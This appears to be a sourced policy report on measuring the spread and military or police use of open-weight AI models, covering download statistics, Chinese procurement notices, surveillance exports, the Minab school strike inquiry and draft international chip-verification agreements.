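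The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long AI companies' logs stay useful to a monitor. If only a closed model can do a task today, its owner can see who is using it for that task. Within a year, an open-weight model will probably be able to do the same task on a computer that outsiders can't monitor.

### Three counts of the same kind of thing

People can run open models on any suitable hardware, so no central source shows how far the models have spread, as Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, points out. Researchers therefore start with download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the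 Chinese total.

In these figures, a download is any request to the server that holds a model's files. Many software companies run automatic tests that fetch a small model repeatedly, and each fetch can count as a download. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which are small enough for such tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Moonshot.

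Download counts can also understate use, which matters more to a monitor than overstating it. An army that downloads a model once and installs it on 1,000 servers adds one to the count. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and users of other download sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by Hugging Face staff and outside researchers, provides a cleaner count of downloads. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. It also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. By this count, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1 per cent of downloads and US models 15.8 per cent. More than half went to models posted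 by unaffiliated users and online communities, some of which repackage other developers' models.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports very different shares from the same project, with 44.2 per cent for China and 27.9 per cent for the United States. The project's public dashboard does not remove repeat downloads from its totals, and the researchers can also credit a repackaged model to its original developer. Either choice could explain the difference. The three counts agree much more closely if one compares only China and the United States.

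| Count | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, cumulative to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 61% |
| Longpre and colleagues, models from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Same project, as reported by The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |

The Chinese lead looks real, but its size depends on the counting method. These figures also don't show who downloaded the models. A "Chinese" download is a download of a Chinese developer's model, possibly by someone in the United States. Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads by the same user, so Hugging Face can evidently tell users apart and may be able to publish totals by the user's country. But a download to a rented server in Virginia would probably still count as American, wherever the customer was.

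### Modified versions and hosted traffic

Users who adapt a model sometimes post the result, usually with a tag that names the original. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 such derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer, but some spam remained.

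Studies usually assign a derivative model the nationality of the model it was built from. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), for instance, classifies 1,792 community models as American or Chinese according to the family they came from. A Brazilian university's version of Qwen counts as Chinese by this method. That makes sense for measuring whose technology is spreading, but it is misleading about who made the derivative.

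Derivatives, or adapted versions of a model, can reveal more about purpose than downloads, because the person who posts one often describes what it is for. A monitor could also count the posted versions whose safeguards someone has removed. But tagging a derivative is largely voluntary, and someone who adapts a model for a military customer has no reason to post the result.

Companies that host open models for others have better evidence of use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through one account, can count the text each model processes. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models' share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero, but the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some developers may still have been using its Llama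 models after they left the top ten.

Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of adoption because its users and choice of models are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand reply that all the usage data they could find show the same trend. The data are consistent about countries but less consistent about companies. Qwen leads in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the most OpenRouter traffic in January. I would trust these sources on the direction of change but not on the ranking of developers.

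The largest models are easier to follow in one respect, because few people can run them at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the compressed version. Many users will therefore go to a hosting company, which has their account details and may keep their requests. Moonshot needs such companies too. Three days after it launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it ran out of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But the hosts are in many countries, and 18 H100s are only about a fortieth of the threshold in BIS's November rule on remote access. An organisation that rents that many chips and installs the model itself will rarely attract attention.

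### What the US government has measured

CAISI, which has a mandate to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, released its first major figures in September 2025. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, and downloads of Qwen's by 135 per cent, according to MEXC's *US government report paints Chinese AI models a security risk*. DeepSeek started from a much lower base, so these percentages are a poor guide to which family was more popular.

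CAISI also used OpenRouter. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

A strong model doesn't always spread quickly. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. A month later, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and under a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its size may have discouraged downloads, and these counts exclude people who used it through a hosting service.

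CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but has no section on adoption. A continuous series of adoption data still has to come from outside researchers.

### Papers and products that name a model

Scientific papers are the best public evidence of who uses open models, because they give the authors' names, their employers and what they used the model for. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research. The software he trained to separate real use from passing mentions was 89 per cent accurate.

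Dunivin then looked at papers that used only one family of models, because these show researchers' preferences most clearly. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of these papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. After adjusting for research field and other factors, he estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Qwen's huge download total therefore doesn't mean that scientists everywhere have adopted it equally.

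Some papers have military authors. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had trained a version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to produce ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. In another paper, two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

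These papers are good evidence that people in military-linked bodies had the weights and tried to adapt them for military work. They don't show that any unit used the results, and the ChatBIT researchers did not state whether anyone had put their tool into service. Counting such papers wouldn't show whether units use the models, because researchers publish prototypes to advance their careers and armies have good reason to keep quiet about systems they rely on. Patent applications don't show use either, since an applicant can describe an invention without deploying it, and patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months.

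Commercial products are harder to trace because companies do not have to tell customers which model they use. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out. Shaping Tomorrow's *Beneath the Leaderboard* (2026) mentions a congressional investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Lawmakers had to ask the companies, which suggests that outsiders can learn little from a finished product.

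### Whether to restrict release

People who want limits on open weights start from the fact that a developer can't recall them after release. A developer that hosts its model can close the account of a customer who turns out to be a weapons designer, but it can't vet people who get copies of open weights from one another. CAISI warns that users who run a model themselves can get around its built-in safeguards, so these are a poor substitute for controlling access.

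Defenders of open weights reply that openness makes the model itself easier to study. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, and any university with enough chips can check the results. Researchers can also archive an open-weight model and repeat an experiment years later, when the owner of a hosted model may have withdrawn it. Whether this outweighs knowing less about the users depends on what the model can do. People have more reason to know who is using a model that can break into hospital networks than who is using one to plan lorry routes.

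Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate over open weights. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they feared the competition. He may be right about their motives, but the risks can still be real. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons for publishing weights.

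The most practical objection to an American restriction is that users would switch to foreign models. Those who lost access to new American weights could download Qwen or Kimi the same day, and the US government would know no more about what they did with them than it does now. The restriction would make a real difference only for a model well ahead of anything already public. The leading open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the US government has few releases of that kind to restrict.

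### Gates, delays and public monitoring

A gated download requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the files. Meta did this with Llama, and its terms banned military use, but the ChatBIT researchers used the model anyway. Gates also become less effective as more users are approved. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 100 users and over 99.99 per cent with 10,000. A gate can work for a small group of security researchers, but for a popular model it mostly just records the users who were willing to identify themselves.

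In a staged release, the developer offers a model through its own service first and publishes the weights later. Chinese developers already do this on a small scale. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, British and American institutes tested its hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

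Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August so that selected security partners could test the model. In Z.ai's own tests, it had scored 54.4 per cent on the same set of tasks, up from its predecessor's 24.4 per cent. Z.ai then published the weights, as CAISI notes in its list of assessments.

Two weeks is enough to measure some of what a model can do, but not to learn who will misuse it or how. Six months of hosted use would give the developer much better evidence, and would give software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find. But a competitor might publish a similar model first, so a developer has little reason to wait that long on its own.

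Public monitoring tries to track what happens after a model is released, without restricting the release itself. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It wanted the government to collect evidence of risks, evaluate it and be ready to act, including by restricting access if necessary. The agency assessed open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what closed models and other technology already allow.

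In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, but his government has kept much of the same approach. It has encouraged open models and told CAISI to study foreign ones. According to a commentary in Just Security, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. The commentary opposes both banning these models and ignoring their risks, and calls for better evidence.

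Better evidence of adoption would have to come largely from the companies that distribute and host the models. For example, CAISI could ask hosts for the total use of Kimi K3.1 Pro in each country. Those totals would probably cover much of the model's use, because it needs more hardware than most users have. The same request would miss much more of the use of the smallest Qwen models, which run on a laptop.

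## Public records of military and police use

An army can run a downloaded model as privately as anyone else, but it generally buys equipment with public money, and many governments publish notices of what they buy. Researchers combine these notices with budgets, company announcements, patents and press reports to work out which AI products armed forces and police have and what they want them for.

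A public purchase normally begins with a tender, in which the buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. After choosing a winner, the buyer publishes an award notice. The winner then delivers the product, which the buyer's staff may or may not use. Outsiders can often trace a purchase up to the award but seldom beyond it. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing, treats tenders as signs of demand and awards as signs of equipment the military "ostensibly received".

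The other records also have weaknesses. The Chinese military publishes a total budget but doesn't break down its equipment spending. Company announcements name products and customers, but sellers have reason to exaggerate. An announcement may sometimes be the only record, because a gift doesn't require a tender. In 2017, for example, Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase surveillance system. Patents and papers show what people are working on. A Reuters review of more than 80 of them, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. As with the ChatBIT papers, this doesn't establish that any unit uses the results.

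### From a notice to a row of data

On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian posted a procurement record on its website. The university works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2001. Reuters found the record, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

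CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains how researchers turn such a notice into data. They copy seven fields from it, including the title and date, and extract the end user, supplier and value from the text by hand. The record of the university's purchase would look roughly like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Buying organisation | Northwestern Polytechnical University |
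| End user | Its management school |
| Supplier | Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology |
| Content | Two Nvidia H200 chips |
| Value | 874,700 yuan |
| Date | 21 October 2026 |
| Competitive or single-source purchase | Not reported |

Someone then has to decide whether the purchase counts as AI. For the 2021 study, CSET searched notice titles for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm" and "intelligent", so it would probably have missed a notice titled "two H200 chips". McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used a much longer list that includes "graphics processor". They also had a language model classify each notice, and a person resolved disagreements between the keywords and the model.

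A researcher can now check the buyer against sanctions lists and the supplier against company registers. In this case, a blacklisted university bought chips that the US would normally refuse to license for it. But the researcher can't tell whether Shaanxi Bosuan's chips entered China under a licence or were smuggled in, or what the management school wants them for.

The university's rental contracts are more informative. In January its cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models. That is about what the management school paid per chip, so a monitor who counted only purchases would miss most of the university's computing power. Another of its institutes wanted at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. That purpose is fairly specific, but it could still be military or civilian, since engineers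 simulate airflow around both missiles and wind turbines.

Many notices omit the end user, which is the most important field. Of the 343 AI contracts in CSET's 2021 data, 331 named the supplier but only 232 named the end user, and 205 gave a value. The military had also replaced parts of some texts with rows of Xs.

### What the Chinese military buys

CSET's 2021 study began with 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards for equipment, and 523 of those contained one of the keywords. Removing false matches, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning", left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards. About a third (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. The researchers often couldn't tell what machine learning, if any, an "intelligent" vehicle contained.

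CSET estimated from public contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or 1.9 per cent of its $86 billion equipment budget. CSET calls this a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But the calculation assumes that AI contracts cost as much on average as other equipment contracts. The public AI contracts averaged only $240,000, and the same budget pays for warships. If AI contracts cost less than average, they account for less than 1.9 per cent of spending, and the PLA could be spending less than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

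CSET identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent were named in US export controls or sanctions.

McFaul and colleagues studied a later and larger set of 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions still held 11 of the top 15 places. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not report state ownership. This group also includes any firm that does not disclose its state shareholders, so the proportion of truly private companies is probably lower.

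Awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. This is an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent reported in the study. These totals are not comparable with the 343 contracts for 2020, because the researchers had since changed their keywords and their definition of AI. The newer study also does not give AI's share of all military contracts.

Awards usually reveal little about purpose, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests are often specific. Units asked for software to support targeting decisions, sensors to find American ships and submarines, systems that recognise people by their walk, and tools for making deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects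 had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers did not count requests by purpose because too many were vague or covered several tasks.

Some requests name the model or chip. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A year earlier, a unit sought to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests are good evidence that parts of the Chinese military want American chips, although Jensen Huang has said that it "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul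 and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess how widely the military uses the chips.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) also cites dozens of procurement notices from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents itself but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

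In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives cited a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range, a facility where soldiers practise attacking and defending computer systems. China's military wanted the range to use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees identified no live operation that had used the model. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice for a cyber range in Anhui province. The two notices may belong to one project, so counting notices could count that project twice.

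### Secret and withdrawn notices

About a quarter of the notices in CSET's 2020 sample were marked confidential or secret. The proportion was 12 per cent for awards, 30 per cent for invitations to bid and 52 per cent for "requirements", in which the military sets out what it needs. Public notices therefore give an incomplete picture of what the military has bought and an even less complete one of what it wants.

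The effect on the AI share could be large. If s is the share of classified awards that concern AI, the share among all the awards in the sample is:

(0.88 × 1.9%) + (0.12 × s)

The overall share is 2.9 per cent if AI makes up 10 per cent of classified awards, and 7.7 per cent if it makes up half. Neither figure includes purchases that the military never posted. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the 9,000 requests they examined, which almost certainly reflects what the military publishes rather than what it buys.

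Withdrawn notices make research harder to check. The requests in the 2026 study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues didn't cite individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't look up a quotation themselves, although the researchers invite readers to contact them with questions. Researchers who start collecting now may also get a misleading sample. If officials remove the most sensitive notices first, the surviving notices from 2023 will look more harmless than those from last month, even if the military's purchases haven't changed.

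Official investigators can draw on secret evidence that they can't always share. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, for example, has a classified annex.

### Surveillance technology around the world

The best-known count of countries using AI for police and domestic surveillance is the AI Global Surveillance Index from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), which presents the index, looked for evidence in 176 countries and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 had facial recognition, 56 had "smart city" or "safe city" platforms that link cameras and other sensors, and 52 had smart policing, which includes software that predicts crime. Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019, so the count is now a historical baseline.

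| Supplier | Countries, 2019 |
|---|---|
| All Chinese companies | 63 |
| Huawei | 50 |
| All US companies | 32 |
| NEC (Japan) | 14 |
| IBM (US) | 11 |
| Palantir (US) | 9 |
| Cisco (US) | 6 |

At least 20 of the 75 countries must have had both Chinese and American technology, since 63 and 32 add up to 95.

Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers. They searched news articles, company documents, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, and ranked the sources in three tiers of reliability. They used blog posts and similar material only when several other sources agreed. They left Angola, Hungary, Peru and several other countries off the list because the evidence was too thin. He warns that Huawei may have had an incentive to advertise its systems, while other companies kept theirs out of the public domain. This difference in publicity could explain part of Huawei's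 lead.

The index records only whether a country has the technology, so a country with one trial in one town counts the same as one with cameras on every street. Feldstein chose not to score countries because he thought that scores based on so little information would introduce too much of the researchers' own bias. He also did not judge whether a government's surveillance was lawful, partly because outsiders rarely know how governments use the equipment.

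This restraint matters when interpreting his finding of AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies but only 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Democracies can afford more technology, and their newspapers are freer to report on it, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they spy on people more.

He also reports that 47 of 65 countries had Chinese surveillance AI in 2019, compared with 18 of the same 65 in a Freedom House study a year earlier. Some of that rise may be because different organisations did the two counts and searched in different ways.

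Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on international trade in surveillance AI. Their paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, finds that China exports much more of it than other countries, and that its lead is larger than in other frontier technologies. A Brookings version with the same title says Chinese developers of facial recognition benefited from large government datasets and government demand.

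Surveillance AI is a more common import in autocracies and weak democracies than elsewhere, and these countries are also more likely to choose a Chinese supplier. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no similar bias towards autocracies and weak democracies in imports of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technologies. This is evidence against the explanations that these countries simply buy many things from China or like surveillance AI from any source. Their governments were also especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI around periods of domestic unrest.

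Their finding is compatible with Feldstein's. He counted countries that use the technology, including those that buy it at home, while they counted imports.

The economists also found that the imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. They suggest that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. They are right to be cautious, because a government that fears protesters might buy cameras and also weaken the courts, and it might have weakened the courts without the cameras. The link with unrest makes it less likely that these governments want the systems only to manage traffic, but it can't show how a particular police force uses them.

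### Papers, patents and investment

Trackers that measure papers, patents and investment, such as the Country Activity Tracker, are better at showing where people develop AI than who acquires it. When a police force buys a finished camera system, for example, none of those measures changes.

The investment figures are easy to misread because a country's total for cross-border deals includes the full value of every deal with at least one investor from that country. ETO explains that it counts deals this way because investors rarely disclose their individual contributions. If American, Japanese and Singaporean funds together put $100 million into a start-up, each country's total rises by $100 million. For patents, the tracker uses the country where the applicant first filed, which is only a proxy for where the inventor works.

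### Maven, Claude and the school in Minab

The 2026 war on Iran shows that knowing a military has bought an AI system can reveal little about how it uses the system, even in a country with an active press and legislature. The American military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps commanders select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

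On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if both statements are true, Claude's role remains unclear, because an officer who makes the final decision may still be relying on a target list that software prepared.

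Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but no published evidence contradicts the claim.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

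The public knows about the findings mainly through leaks. Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased review. It listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. His headline goes further than the investigation, which listed AI as one cause among several. Erfan doesn't identify the AI, which could have been Claude, another part of Maven or a different system.

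To find out how the military used Maven, an investigator would need the military's own records of what staff asked the system, what it returned, which component produced the answer, and who checked it against newer images. Contracts wouldn't help much, because they often cover almost any use. When the Pentagon bought AI tools from Google and other companies in July 2025, officials described uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

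## Proposals for monitoring between states under an agreement

American lawmakers have struggled to get the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike. A foreign government would have even less chance of getting them, unless the United States had agreed beforehand to share such records. Rival states have made such agreements about missiles and poison gas, but not about AI. Researchers have drafted several for AI, but most of the methods in them have only been described or tested on a small scale in laboratories.

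### What existing agreements disclose

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) names nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models for controlling AI chips. The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a simpler model.

| Arrangement | What states disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms deliveries to non-members, licences granted or refused for sensitive goods with civilian and military uses | Other members, in confidence |
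| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Yearly imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons | The public |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons stocks, production sites, civilian plants that handle certain chemicals | Inspectors of the Convention's own organisation |

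States could count AI chips much as they count tanks, because each chip is an object that can carry a serial number. But the UN Register covers only items that cross a border. It would list the 500 chips in the Malaysian data centre once, as an import, and would not show who rented them afterwards. Wassenaar members could share information about chip export licences, but China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are not members.

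*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Most of these companies are in the US or in places allied with it. China's chip makers are the main exception, so an agreement without China would miss their output. Taiwan's unusual legal status need not be an obstacle, since Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the US and the IAEA.

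Large data centres are about as visible as nuclear plants, but AI chips are much easier to move than missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), inspectors stood outside former missile factories, weighed the larger vehicles that came out and X-rayed some of them. These checks could miss AI chips, which are small enough to carry out in a rucksack.

The line between peaceful and banned use is the hardest part of earlier arms control treaties to copy for AI. The INF Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two missiles and argues that no comparable physical measurement can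 show whether an AI system will be harmful. The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a problem closer to that of AI. Waterworks use chlorine and armies have used it as a weapon, so the Convention bans toxic chemicals by purpose and checks whether a state's types and quantities fit a peaceful one. Drafters of AI agreements mostly limit the size of training runs instead of judging purpose, much as a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

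*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring to the environmental samples its inspectors take, but warns that such analogies have significant limits. One limit is that particles of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years, while a chip's power use leaves no trace once the work stops, so a sensor has to be in place before the violation.

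Nuclear inspection also developed slowly. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but according to Belfield, states did not agree on its model inspection rules until the early 1970s.

### A chip's life under the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the full text of a possible treaty, led by the United States and China. The treaty would track chips from manufacture to disposal.

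1. **Production.** Monitors would track the manufacture of processors and memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
2. **Registration.** Within 120 days, each state would bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) into a declared site. It would register the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and update the register at least every 90 days.
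3. **Transfers.** States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move.
4. **Use.** Operators would declare what their chips were doing. Inspectors would check this with cameras, sensors and repeated calculations, and could have the chips switched off if the checks were inconclusive.
5. **Scrapping.** A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

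For chips outside this system, the draft relies on intelligence services and informants. States would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them, as in several nuclear treaties. They would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and contracts forbidding people to report violations would be void. Interviewers would also talk to AI researchers, which is feasible partly because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 of them.

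The Malaysian data centre would have to declare its 500 chips. The register wouldn't list the Shanghai company, because it records only machines and sites. But the operator would have to declare the tenant's work, which could affect even a company that plans lorry routes. If the chips are H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed, retraining the French model on all of them would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in under six hours. After 56 hours it would reach 10^23, the limit for further training of existing models. The company would then need an exemption, which the draft allows for activities that officials consider safe.

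Inspectors could also visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, every member of a council, initially the US and China, must consent to an inspection. The two countries whose compliance matters most could therefore each block inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's own council votes to stop it.

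Belfield suggests starting with a lighter system in which six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report transfers of their most advanced chips to a shared register. The last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip disappeared, and auditors would check entries at random. Later, members would refuse to sell such chips to countries without certified rules for AI. Belfield expects a group of US allies to do this without China, which makes it easier to begin but leaves out the main rival.

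### Where eight proposals agree and differ

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the measures in eight proposals. Four set limits on training: the draft agreement, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification methods: the proposals by Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

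| Measure | Proposals with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 | Aguirre |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Al Ramiah |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | Miotti, Wasil |
| Inspections of suspected sites | 6 | Miotti, Aguirre |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Al Ramiah, Aguirre |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Al Ramiah, Miotti, Aguirre |
| Repeating declared calculations | 3 | Al Ramiah, Miotti, Aguirre, Wasil, Harack |
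| Moving chips into monitored sites | 1 | All but the draft agreement |

The comparison is a little rough. For example, it shows no location register for Al Ramiah and colleagues, although they propose a global register of the chip supply. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably in how each paper defines a location register.

The overlap among seven of the eight proposals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several were not developed independently. Scher is lead author on two of the proposals, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their measures from one of those two.

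The proposals differ more over where to set limits. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and Miotti and Aguirre above 10^27. The smallest cluster that would need monitoring or a licence is 16 H100s in the draft agreement. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal set this threshold by computing speed, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively at the chip's 16-bit rate.

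These numbers matter because small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the system, watching the chips in it, and finding those outside it. They conclude that the third fails first. Satellites can pick out most sites of 10,000 H100e or more, but a site of 1,000 may have the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The draft agreement's limit is 16 H100e, about 1/600 of the size that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

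Below that size, a monitor depends largely on informants. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 per cent chance each year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a year is 87 per cent if 200 people know, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. The offer of asylum matters because the chance per person could be far below 1 per cent in a country where informants fear for their families.

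### Proving what a chip was used for

An operator could satisfy any inspector by handing over its code, data and weights, but no company or army would want to do that. Most proposals therefore try to let the operator prove that its declaration is true while revealing little else to the inspector.

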